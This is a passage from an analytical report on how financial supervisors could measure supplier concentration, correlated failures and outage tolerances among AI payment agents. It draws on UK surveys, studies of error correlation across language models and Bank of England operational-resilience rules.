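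The HHI needs only a little more data, because small suppliers add very little once their shares are squared. Forty-six suppliers with 1 per cent each together add only 46 points. A supervisor can therefore estimate the HHI well from accurate figures for the big suppliers and rough ones for the rest. It should also publish the individual shares, because the index does not show which supplier the ecosystem depends on most.

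### Concentration one layer down

A supervisor who looked only at models would report nearly three equal suppliers, even though a failure at cloud A would stop 750 of the 1,000 agents. This mistake is easy to make because a business usually knows which model it chose but may not know where that model runs.

The remedy is to list everything each agent depends on, at every layer, and count how many agents would stop if each item failed on its own. Lower layers are not always more concentrated. For example, if model 1 ran on clouds A and B at once, and either could carry the full load, a failure at cloud A would stop only the 300 agents on model 2.

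Real supply chains combine both patterns. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic received 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through the three big clouds, up from 11 per cent in 2023. It has also committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the coming years. One model provider therefore has several hosts, which may limit the damage if one of them fails. A business that buys Claude and a rival's model through the same Amazon account, however, may depend on one host for both. Revenue figures don't show how common either case is, because the company that bills for a request may not own the data centre that handles it.

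Ownership also links providers. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9 per cent in Anthropic and is also its supplier, distributor and competitor. One of the Financial Stability Board's suggested indicators sensibly accounts for such links by counting the critical AI services that depend on a single provider or on "closely connected" ones.

Counting whole companies can also overstate the risk. Large clouds consist of separate regions, and many outages affect only one of them. If models 1 and 2 run in different regions of cloud A, most faults there would stop either 450 or 300 agents, and only a company-wide fault, for instance in the login system, would stop all 750. A supervisor should calculate the share both by company and by region.

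### Why equal shares can carry unequal risk

Two providers may each serve 30 per cent of agents, but losing one may be far more dangerous than losing the other. The difference usually depends on how important the agents' work is and whether the businesses using them have a usable alternative.

How quickly a business can switch depends on what it has built around the model. *Vendor Lock-In Is Measured in Time, Not Money*, a TechTrenches blog post by an engineer who runs document-search systems for dozens of clients, compares replacing a chat model with replacing an embedding model. To replace a chat model, the engineer redirects the software to another one and repeats the quality tests. An embedding model is much harder to replace. It converts each document into a long list of numbers so that software can search by meaning, and another model's numbers are incompatible with the old ones. When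 OpenAI announced that it would retire one such model, and withdrew the announcement the same day, the engineer estimated that re-processing every client's documents would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. These figures are one practitioner's estimate, but the difference between the two kinds of model applies generally. If a payment agent uses a chat model to read invoices and an embedding model to match them with past orders, the business can't finish switching until it has replaced the embedding model.

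A customer willing to switch providers also needs another provider with spare capacity. The FPC's warning about shared backups applies here. If the providers of models 2 and 3 had room for only 150 of model 1's 450 agents, the other 300 could not move, however good their contracts were. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an industry group said that the concentrated supply of computing capacity and specialist expertise could limit firms' ability to respond when a widely used service is disrupted. In a later report, summarised in German in HeadTopics' *Bank of England*, a Bank of England expert panel predicted that firms' ability to replace providers will probably grow more slowly than their use of AI. The panel includes staff from Amazon and Microsoft, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

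Businesses often respond by contracting with several providers. In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, a commentary in Fortune, Messer (2026) reports that the share of enterprises running three or more families of models rose from 68 to 81 per cent. These enterprises do not necessarily have fallbacks, since a company may use one model for programming, another for customer service and a third for translation, with no substitute planned for any of them. In the payment ecosystem, a business on model 1 that keeps model 2 in reserve is protected against a fault in model 1 but not against a fault at cloud A.

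A backup on a different host does offer that protection. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, describes two British digital banks that run on Amazon's cloud. Starling runs entirely there, while Monzo also keeps a standby recovery system on Google's cloud. A table of market shares would count both banks as Amazon customers, although a long Amazon outage could affect Monzo much less, depending on how much of its business the standby can handle.

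Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also complicate the count. The Financial Stability Board points out that firms can store these models on their own premises, which reduces their dependence on any provider. If model 3 were open-weight and its 250 businesses ran it on their own computers, each would in effect be its own supplier. For outages, the HHI at the model layer would then be about 2,930, and the effective number would be 3.4 instead of 2.8. The businesses could also decide when to install updates, while outside vendors, as the Bank's consortium noted, often change their models at short notice. For mistakes built into model 3, however, the 250 copies would still count as one supplier. Even models from different companies can make the same mistakes, which a count of suppliers does not measure.

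### Counting the services that would stop

A better indicator combines all of these factors by asking, for each provider, what share of critical services would still be down at the end of the permitted time if that provider failed. For provider p:

Sₚ = Σ wᵢxᵢₚ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of critical service i, such as the value of its payments. The term xᵢₚ is 1 if the service would still be down when the time runs out and 0 if it would have recovered.

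Suppose 300 of the 1,000 businesses make payments that cannot wait until tomorrow, such as wages, and that the supervisor gives each business the same weight. Of the 300, 90 use model 1, 60 use model 2 and 150 use model 3. Some have tested a fallback that works within the day. Among those on model 1, 40 can move to model 2 and 20 to model 3. Ten of those on model 2 can move to model 3, and 30 of those on model 3 can move to model 1. Model 3 has room for only 20 more businesses, and the other models have room for everyone who can move.

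| Provider that fails | Share of all agents | Critical businesses affected | Recover within the day | Still stopped | Share of critical businesses stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 45% | 90 | 60 | 30 | 10% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 60 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Model 3 | 25% | 150 | 30 | 120 | 40% |
| Cloud A | 75% | 150 | 20 | 130 | 43% |

Model 1 has the largest share of agents, but its failure would do the least damage, while the failure of the smallest model would do the most. A supervisor who relied on market shares would have put pressure on the wrong provider. At cloud A, 30 businesses have a tested route to model 3, but there is room for only 20. Even this result is optimistic, because less urgent customers could take those places first.

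The figures depend heavily on the time allowed. If these payments had to be sent within an hour, fewer fallbacks would work in time and every share in the last column could rise. The indicator also measures only the consequences of a failure, so a provider with a high score may still be very unlikely to fail.

Its main weakness is the data it needs. Businesses have to identify their critical payments and know whether their fallbacks work, and untested claims would make the result look too good. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, expects them to stress-test their AI systems, maintain fallback options and understand their reliance on a single model. Firms that do this will already have much of the data the supervisor needs, which it could collect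 through a register of suppliers.

Few authorities are close to measuring concentration this way. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and found little evidence that any of them assessed in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service. The Board suggests comparing the cost and performance of widely used models, partly through public leaderboards. These comparisons can help a business identify a good alternative, but it also needs to know whether it could move its payments there the same day.

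### What surveys have measured

The best public series on AI suppliers comes from the Bank of England and the FCA's repeated surveys of financial firms in Britain. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) compares results for 2024 with those for 2022. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the latest figures.

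| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three model providers | 18% | 44% | 54% |
| Top three cloud providers | somewhat above 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Top three data providers | 25% | 33% | – |
| AI systems or use cases that third parties supply | 17% | 33% | 39% |

The 2024 figures in the first three rows are shares of mentions. The surveyors asked each firm to list its top three providers of cloud, models and data, then calculated how often the most popular providers appeared among all the names. The figures do not show how much firms used each provider, although the Financial Stability Board described the cloud figure as a share of "cloud usage". The 2026 figures are shares of reported provider relationships, a similar kind of count.

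Counting mentions can understate dependence. If ten firms each name provider X and two other providers that nobody else uses, X receives 10 of the 30 mentions, or 33 per cent, and the top three receive 40 per cent. Yet all ten firms would have trouble if X failed. The count also gives a small broker's minor supplier the same weight as a major bank's main one. This distortion could be large, because the ten respondents with the most AI systems ran 62 per cent of the systems that firms rated highly material in 2026.

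The trend is uncertain too. The survey had 118 respondents in 2024 and, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 in 2026. Only 105 of the 196 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed findings are based on their answers. The mix of firms and the questions had also changed, so the results describe the participants and not the whole sector. The latest model figure covers providers of model APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model. This may be a narrower group than the model providers of earlier years.

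The kind of AI that firms buy has also changed. Foundation models accounted for 17 per cent of use cases in 2024, while generative AI made up 56 per cent of reported systems in 2026. Some of the jump from 18 to 54 per cent probably reflects firms moving into a market that was already concentrated, rather than one market becoming more concentrated. This doesn't make a bank that now depends on a large language model any safer, but it matters when extrapolating the trend.

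The data on critical uses are more worrying than the headline shares. Third parties supplied 53 per cent of highly material systems in 2026. The 2024 figures imply about a third, since outside systems made up a third of all use cases and were as likely as the rest to be rated highly material. Firms also described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan.

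The survey provides much less evidence about agents that act alone. Among the firms that answered in full, 80 per cent had deployed agents, but most of those agents recommend actions that people decide on and carry out. Only 2 per cent of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers. The concentration figures therefore mostly describe AI in general, and the supply of payment agents may be either more concentrated or less.

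Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) measures dependence differently, by asking which providers each organisation uses. Among industry respondents, 76 per cent used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's, 35 per cent Anthropic's and 15 per cent those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. These figures add up to 183 per cent because many firms use several providers, so they cannot be squared and summed to give an HHI. They do show what share of firms uses each provider, and they imply that at least 33 per cent use both OpenAI and Google. The top three cloud providers served more than 80 per cent of industry respondents. This figure is not directly comparable with the British 79 per cent, because it is a share of firms and the British figure is a share of relationships.

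OpenAI's models were also the most popular among the regulators who responded, with 48 per cent using them. A supervisor that analyses outages with the same model as the firms it oversees could lose its own tools during an outage, so it should include itself in the count.

### When concentration makes a system safer

A few big suppliers may be better than many small ones, because big suppliers can afford stronger security and more reliable engineering, and a weak supplier puts everyone connected to it at risk. The Financial Stability Board accepts that well-resourced providers can improve firms' cyber and operational resilience, and warns that using too many providers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

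The payment ecosystem illustrates when this argument succeeds. Suppose models 1, 2 and 3 are each down on one day in 100, independently of one another, and a single large supplier could serve all 1,000 agents and would be down on only one day in 500. Moving to the single supplier would cut the average number of agents down per day from ten to two. If harm is proportional to the number of agents stopped, the single supplier is clearly better.

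Harm may grow faster than the number of agents that stop together, because banks and support staff can handle a few stranded businesses more easily than hundreds at once. If harm grows with the square of that number, a single supplier has to be about 2.8 times as reliable as each of the three models to do equally well. This figure equals the effective number of models because that number is calculated from the HHI, which is also a sum of squares. A single supplier that is five times as reliable as each model would still do better than the three together.

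The result changes if serious harm begins only when more than 500 agents stop on the same day. With three models, at least two would have to fail on the same day, which would happen about once in nine years. The single supplier would cause a stoppage that large about every 500 days, even though it is much more reliable than each of the three models.

The case for concentration therefore depends on how harm grows with size and how much more reliable the large supplier is. Customers are poorly placed to judge that reliability. In the 2026 British survey, 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent did so for third-party systems. For those, most relied on vendors' assurances and contracts instead. The comparison also leaves out the fact that a single supplier would leave businesses without a fallback.

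The case for diversity depends just as much on the assumption that the models fail independently, but models 1 and 2 share a cloud. If cloud A fails on one day in 500, it would stop 750 agents as often as the single supplier would stop all 1,000. Two models would also fail together on some other days, so the ecosystem with three models would have more than 500 agents stopped slightly more often than the ecosystem with one.

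## Measuring whether agents fail together

Provider shares show which agents could stop together. A supervisor has to look at actual failures to learn how often this happens and whether agents on unrelated models make the same mistakes.

### Three problems that need different data

People use "correlated failure" for three different problems. In a joint outage, agents stop working at the same time. In a shared mistake, they keep working but make the same error. In crowding, many agents take the same action, which is reasonable for each of them and harmful only in total.

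| Problem | Example from the payment ecosystem | Data the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint outage | Model 1 goes down and 450 agents stop paying | The number of agents down in each hour or day, with the model, cloud and tools each one uses |
| Shared mistake | Agents on models 1 and 3 both read the due date 04/05 as 5 April when it means 4 May | Every agent's answers to the same tasks, along with the right answers |
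| Crowding | On the same morning, hundreds of agents move spare cash out of the same bank | Every agent's actions, including the correct ones, with time, amount and recipient |

An ecosystem can have one of these problems without the others. For example, businesses that run their own copies of model 3 would rarely have outages at the same time but could all misread the same invoice.

Shared mistakes are harder to notice than outages, because an agent that pays the wrong supplier will usually report a successful payment. They cause a sudden disruption only if many agents run into the same problem at about the same time, for instance when a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices. Crowding does not appear in a failure log, because no agent has failed.

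### Correlation and the effective number of agents

The calculation for outages starts with a record for each agent that contains a 1 for every period in which it failed and a 0 for every other period. If two agents each fail in a share p of periods, the correlation between their records is:

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper about giving the same task to several agents and taking the majority answer, uses this form. The term p² is how often both agents would fail if they were independent. A correlation of 0 means they fail together only that often, and 1 means that whenever one fails, the other does too. For example, if two agents each fail on 5 per cent of days, they would both fail on 0.25 per cent of days if they were independent. If they actually both fail on 1.675 per cent of days, the correlation is 0.3.

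The average correlation across all pairs gives the effective number of independent agents:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If N agents fail independently, each with probability p, the variance of the share that fails is p(1 − p) ÷ N. A correlation of ρ between each pair of agents' failures multiplies this variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The effective number is the number of independent agents that would produce the same variance, which is N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

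For the 1,000 payment agents, a correlation of 0.3 gives an effective number of 1,000 ÷ 300.7, or about 3.3. If each agent fails on 5 per cent of days, 50 are down on an average day whatever the correlation. But the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is about 7 agents if they are independent and about 120 if the correlation is 0.3. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, and even a million agents with the same correlation would have an effective number of about 3.3.

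This measure and the one for provider shares give the same result if every failure comes from the underlying model and the three models fail independently. The correlation is then 1 for two agents on the same model and 0 for any other pair. The average over all pairs is 0.354, and the effective number is 2.8, the same as the effective number of models. Provider shares are therefore enough only when agents on the same model always fail together and agents on different models fail together only by chance. Failure records show how far the real ecosystem departs from that. Faults in individual businesses' own software would raise the effective number, while outages in a shared cloud would lower it.

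The supervisor does not have to compare all 499,500 pairs of agents. Since correlation determines how much the daily total varies, it can work backwards from the number of agents down each day. If V is the variance of that number, the average correlation is roughly:

ρ ≈ (V ÷ (Np(1 − p)) − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

Businesses would only have to report whether their agents were working. The estimate is rough if some agents are much less reliable than others. The supervisor would also still need to know each agent's suppliers to find out why the agents failed together.

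### Why the average correlation is not enough

Suppose each of 1,000 agents fails 5 per cent of the time, and a fault that hits all of them at once accounts for 4 of those 5 percentage points. All 1,000 then fail together 4 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, the probability of this would be 0.05 to the power of 1,000, which has about 1,300 zeros after the decimal point. Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure. A standard measure of it is the share of a component's failures that the shared cause explains, here four fifths.

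The correlation in this example is 0.79, which looks alarming. But two populations can have the same failure rate and correlation and still differ greatly in their risk of a very large failure. Take 1,000 agents that each fail on 5 per cent of days, with a correlation of 0.3. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models correlation by having all agents share one outcome with a probability equal to the correlation, and otherwise treating them as independent. Under this model, all 1,000 agents fail together on 1.5 per cent of days, or five or six days a year. In another population, each agent has an independent 33.5 per cent chance of failing on the same 15 per cent or so of days, and none fail on other days. The failure rate and correlation are still 5 per cent and 0.3, but more than 400 agents almost never fail on the same day.

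The supervisor should therefore measure how often a given share of agents fails at once, for several different shares. The table below gives these frequencies for the payment ecosystem, using the same outage rates as before: one day in 100 for each model and, in the last column only, one day in 500 for cloud A.

| | Agents fail independently | Models fail independently | Models and cloud A can fail |
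|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Effective number of agents | 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| At least 250 agents down | practically never | every 34 days | every 32 days |
| At least 500 agents down | practically never | every 9 years | every 14 months |
| At least 750 agents down | practically never | every 27 years | every 16 months |

Including the cloud barely changes the average correlation but makes it about eight times as likely that half the agents are down on a given day. If serious harm begins when 500 agents are down, a supervisor who tracked only the correlation would miss most of the increase in risk.

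The chance of large joint failures also determines how much a business gains from redundancy, such as having several agents read each invoice and taking a majority vote. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches a floor, which is essentially the chance of meeting a task that each agent is more likely to get wrong than right.

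Even a small correlation between agents' errors can make voting much less reliable. *The Six Sigma Agent* claims that a vote among eleven agents, each wrong 5 per cent of the time, could keep errors down to 3.4 per million even with a correlation of 0.99. This is an algebra mistake. Under the paper's formula for correlated errors, a correlation of 0.99 gives an error rate of about 5 per cent, no better than a single agent's, and a correlation of 0.01 gives about 500 errors per million.

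Large joint failures are rare, so direct evidence about them accumulates slowly. If a year of records has no day when half the agents were down at once, the true chance of such a day could still be as high as 0.8 per cent, or about three days a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Nuclear engineers face the same difficulty with backup equipment such as pumps. The 2020 update of Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* used 15 years of failure reports from American plants. It includes alpha factors, which give the chance that a failure in a group of components takes out exactly one of them, exactly two, and so on.

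A supervisor of AI agents cannot wait 15 years for data, but it can partly make up for the shortage by estimating how often each shared component fails. Cloud A, for instance, will have a much longer record of outages than the payment agents that run on it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Models that share components, such as training data, tend to fail on the same cases, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest tests of this. It used two public leaderboards, one on which 349 language models answered the same 12,032 multiple-choice questions and another on which 71 models answered the same 14,042. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both gave the same answer when both were wrong.

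When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60 per cent on the smaller one. If each had picked a wrong answer at random, they would have agreed 13 and 33 per cent of the time. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models. As models improve, switching to a rival's model may therefore provide less protection against shared errors.

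This measure is useful for comparing models, but it does not show how often both are wrong, which a supervisor also needs to know. Two models that are each wrong on 5 per cent of questions could both be wrong on as many as 5 per cent or on almost none.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated prediction markets to test how much a group of agents gains from its size. Traders in these markets bet on which answer is right, and the price serves as the group's forecast. In each trial, ten agents running on the same small language model bet on 50 two-answer questions about common misconceptions. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time. Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 did not improve accuracy, and the effective number of independent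 agents stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. Often, all the agents were right or all were wrong.

They then compared four models from different developers. The average error correlation between agents on the same model was 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between agents on different models it was 0.40, which made ten equivalent to about 2.2. Giving ten agents on the same model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, raised the effective number of independent forecasters from about 1.6 to 2.

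Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of open models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. If this holds more widely, a provider could make its agents fail together more often by retraining its model, even if no provider's market share changed. The tests used fairly small models and only two-option questions. Questions about popular misconceptions may also exaggerate the correlation, because the models have probably read the same false claims.

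Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation between models from different companies. He asked versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini from 2024 and 2025 for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro estimates that all three together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, though the formula above gives 1.2. Some questions were old enough for the models to have seen the outcomes in training, but the correlation was 0.78 after he removed the 27 per cent he suspected of this.

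The correlation of 0.77 partly reflects surprising events rather than flaws the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even two perfect forecasters with the same information would have a correlation of 1. Spiro cites earlier research in which human forecasters typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. This suggests that shared surprises do not fully explain the models' higher correlation, although the humans and models were not compared directly on the same questions. His main results come from a single prompt, but he found similar patterns when he tried other wordings on some of the questions.

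These studies test whether models answer questions alike. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to what a payment agent does. Three models from different companies read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, with ten attempts per substance. On the seven substances with more than one statement, the best model never failed in 70 attempts, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. If the models failed independently, the two weaker ones should have failed on the same attempt about three times, but they never did.

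The lack of overlap between the two models' failures is less encouraging than it seems. All seven of the middle model's failures were on one substance, and the weakest model's were on three others, so the 70 attempts amount to only seven separate test cases. By chance alone, the two models' failures would have fallen on different substances 57 per cent of the time. The majority vote failed once, when a server error removed the middle model's answer and the weakest model left out a hazard statement. The vote then needed both remaining models to agree, so the weakest model's mistake was enough to make the whole system fail.

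### What counts as too much agreement

All these correlations are measured against a baseline of how often independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that there is no neutral way to set this baseline. They reanalysed the two leaderboards from the 2025 study of correlated errors, which Garg also co-wrote. When they changed the baseline to allow for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

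Two agents can fail together because they find the same tasks difficult, even if nothing else connects them. Suppose 90 per cent of invoices are routine and an agent gets 1 per cent of them wrong. The other 10 per cent are handwritten, and it gets 41 per cent of those wrong, so its overall error rate is 5 per cent. A second agent has the same error rates on each type but no other connection to the first. Both will be wrong on about 1.7 per cent of invoices, compared with 0.25 per cent if each had a 5 per cent chance of error on every invoice. The correlation between their errors is 0.30 under a baseline that uses only the overall error rate, and zero under one that accounts for handwriting.

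Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so an analyst can always choose one that makes monoculture disappear. The choice of models can also hide it. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, because any question they all got wrong looked hard. The correlation became visible as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. A supervisor who studies only similar models can therefore miss how similar they are. The same objection applies to any index based on model similarity, including the AI Monoculture Index.

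Jo and colleagues do not rule out monoculture. When they allowed for more than one kind of ability, the models on the larger leaderboard split into two groups. These groups corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to the subjects the models were good at, which suggests a real shared influence. On the smaller leaderboard, the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar to reveal their dependence.

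*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter baseline than the 2025 study. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. The models still agreed on wrong answers more often than the baseline predicted. But the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so two models that fail on the same hard questions would still appear to agree more than expected.

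Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which models fail together without testing them on the task itself. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how much the patterns in two models' text overlapped. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. A supervisor could run this check without access to a model's internal workings. But the relationship was modest, and they did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

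The supervisor's main question is how likely half the agents are to fail at once, and answering it does not require settling the dispute about baselines. If a large supplier sends handwritten invoices to all 1,000 businesses on the same day, about 410 agents will get theirs wrong, whether or not anyone calls this monoculture. The supervisor does need a baseline to choose a remedy. If the agents fail together because handwriting is hard for every model, spreading them across more providers will not help much, and it would be better for people to check those invoices. If only the agents on model 1 fail, using more providers would help.

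### Fixing the choices in advance

Jo and colleagues recommend that evaluators choose a set of reasonable baselines based on what they believe about the models, check whether their conclusions hold under all of them, and investigate any differences. Supervisors have a further reason to publish these choices before they see any results. Model providers will tend to prefer flexible baselines, which make their products look more independent. For the payment ecosystem, the supervisor could commit to five things:

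1. The agents it covers. It would include agents from every provider, weighted by the number of businesses that use them. It would also test some very different models from outside the ecosystem, so that a weakness common to all the payment agents does not look like a hard question.
2. The tasks. It would draw a fresh sample of real invoices each quarter in their usual proportions, and test unusual types separately. Businesses would have to remove confidential details.
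3. The definition of failing together. For outages, this could mean that at least 250, 500 or 750 agents could not pay on the same day. For mistakes, it could mean that agents serving at least half the businesses got the same invoice wrong, with a separate count of those that made the identical error.
4. The baselines. One would allow only for each model's overall accuracy, another would also allow for the difficulty of each invoice, and a third would use the clerks who did the work before. The comparison with clerks would show how much correlation the agents add, since people misread bad handwriting too.
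5. The treatment of uncertainty. It would count separate incidents and separate types of invoice, not individual failures.

The supervisor would report the chance of a large joint failure first, with the excess over each baseline next to it. If the excess appears under one baseline but not another, the supervisor should say so. These figures would be more useful than a single index of monoculture, though harder to summarise.

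### When benchmark results do not carry over

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, in proportions that the test's designers chose. Agents in real use handle a different mix, and this alone can change the correlation. In the invoice example, 10 per cent of the invoices were handwritten and the correlation was 0.30. If only 1 per cent are handwritten in practice, the correlation for the same two agents is about 0.11. Tunctürk and colleagues include this mix explicitly in their method, though they had to assume it in their experiment because they had no usage log.

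The software around a model can also make agents more or less alike. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools or memory, which they note could increase or reduce the differences between models. If all 1,000 payment agents look up bank details in the same online directory, one wrong entry could mislead agents on all three models. A rule that a person must approve large payments would stop some shared mistakes that a benchmark would count.

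Multiple-choice tests limit the ways a model can be wrong. When there are only three wrong answers, models that err will often choose the same one, but a payment agent can get the amount, date, supplier or account wrong. Agents might make identical errors much less often in use, but businesses would still have trouble if their agents all made different payment errors on the same day.

Benchmarks also tend to ignore outages. Tunctürk and colleagues excluded three calls that failed because of server errors from their per-model counts. This makes sense for measuring how well a model reads, but for a supervisor those calls are part of the evidence. A benchmark result also applies only to the model version tested.

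Benchmarks are therefore most useful for finding pairs of models that deserve closer study. To check benchmark results against real use, the supervisor could have agents on several models process the same small sample of live invoices, with only one agent able to make the payment. How often the agents are wrong together would reflect the actual mix of invoices and the tools they use. Tunctürk and colleagues similarly suggest using models' disagreements on fresh tasks to estimate what share of their failures has a common cause.

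### When no agent is wrong

Crowding is the hardest of the three problems to measure because each action can look correct. Kim and colleagues provide some of the nearest evidence, in a simulation of hiring. Twenty language models rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms used the ratings to interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each chose applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model that it picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job, but applying to more firms would have done little to help an applicant whom the models underrated.

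An average correlation can hide the chance that every firm rejects the same applicant, which is what matters to the applicant. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study this chance for each individual case and show that a set of models can be accurate overall and still all reject the same qualified people, if the training data contained nobody like those people. In the payment ecosystem, this could happen to a small supplier whose invoices have an unusual layout. Every customer's agent might cautiously hold its payments for checking, and the supplier could run out of cash. The supervisor would see this only by counting held payments per supplier across all the agents.

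Identical behaviour is not always harmful. In a second simulation, Kim and colleagues let each firm fill one job and each applicant accept one offer. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because several firms wanted the same people, who could choose among them. The firms did worse, since they were less likely to hire the best applicants. A measure of how similarly agents act would therefore have to be paired with a measure of who is harmed.

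For payment agents that move businesses' spare cash between banks, the supervisor could record the largest hourly outflow from each bank and compare it with the cash the bank has available. It could also compare these outflows with those from before the businesses used agents, or with those of similar businesses that don't use them. An agent that moves its owner's money to a safer bank would pass any accuracy test, so the risk would be visible only in the total outflow from each bank.

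## Measuring outages and setting a limit on their length

Most of the 450 businesses that depend on model 1 will barely notice if it fails for ten minutes, but their suppliers may go unpaid that day if it fails for a whole afternoon. A supervisor therefore has to measure how long agents stay down, as well as how many can stop together, and decide in advance how long is too long. UK regulators already require banks to make this decision by setting impact tolerances.

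### How impact tolerances work

The rules appear in *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Each firm lists its important business services, meaning services to outside users whose disruption could endanger the firm, its policyholders or the country's financial stability. For each service, the firm sets at least one impact tolerance, which must include a length of time.

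To find the limit, a firm can imagine that the service is down for a given period and judge the damage. If the damage is bearable, it imagines longer outages until it reaches the point where further disruption would put the firm or the system at risk. If that point comes after five days, the tolerance must be no longer than five days. Firms that the FCA also regulates set a separate tolerance for the FCA's objectives, though the two can be the same length.

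The PRA tells firms to assume that a disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability. Otherwise, a bank might argue that an outage was too unlikely to need a plan. The rule suits AI agents because a supervisor with a year or two of records cannot estimate the probability of a rare outage but can still work out the effects of a day without payments.

An impact tolerance differs from a risk appetite, which is the amount of risk a firm is willing to take, mainly because it limits the damage regardless of how likely that damage is. A risk appetite usually weighs damage against likelihood, so a bank might accept a one per cent chance per year of losing a day's payments.

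A supplier's promised uptime is a separate measure, the share of time that the supplier expects its system to work. A supplier that breaks the promise typically owes its customers a discount, but the discount doesn't prevent harm such as wages being paid late. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to stay within its tolerances whether or not it relies on outside suppliers, so the bank needs a supplier or a fallback good enough to keep it within them.

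Suppliers also may not know how long their customers can wait. In 2024 Sasha Mills, who oversaw payment systems and similar infrastructure at the Bank of England, said that the firms running this infrastructure needed to consult their users and the wider market more when setting tolerances, according to PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience*. A company that sells models to payment agents has even less contact with the people waiting for payment.

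Time alone can be a poor measure, because two outages of the same length can stop very different numbers of payments. The PRA therefore suggests combining time with volume or value. For example, a firm might limit how many hours a service can run below a set percentage of its normal capacity. The tolerance must also hold at peak times, and firms should consider whether related services could fail at the same time.

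The PRA's impact tolerances limit a single disruption and, by design, don't account for how often disruptions happen. The Bank of England warned in its 2024 paper on operational resilience that a series of small incidents could also threaten financial stability if their combined effect was large enough or people lost confidence. A supervisor who adopts impact tolerances for AI agents would therefore also need to keep a running count of outages.

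### The tolerance for the whole system

Individual firms set most tolerances, but the FPC has set one for the financial system as a whole. Its limit for completing critical payments is the end of the day they are due (the value date). Banks and payment systems that matter to financial stability have to consider this limit when they set their own.

The FPC has accepted that meeting the deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it, because a bank that restarts too soon with bad records could send money to the wrong people. It reached this view after a 2022 exercise about corrupted data in a retail payment system. Liz Oakes, a member of the committee, said in May 2026 that firms should plan, test and prepare alternatives for cases where restoring the service would be harmful or impossible. One alternative from the 2022 exercise was to give customers credit so they could keep buying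 things.

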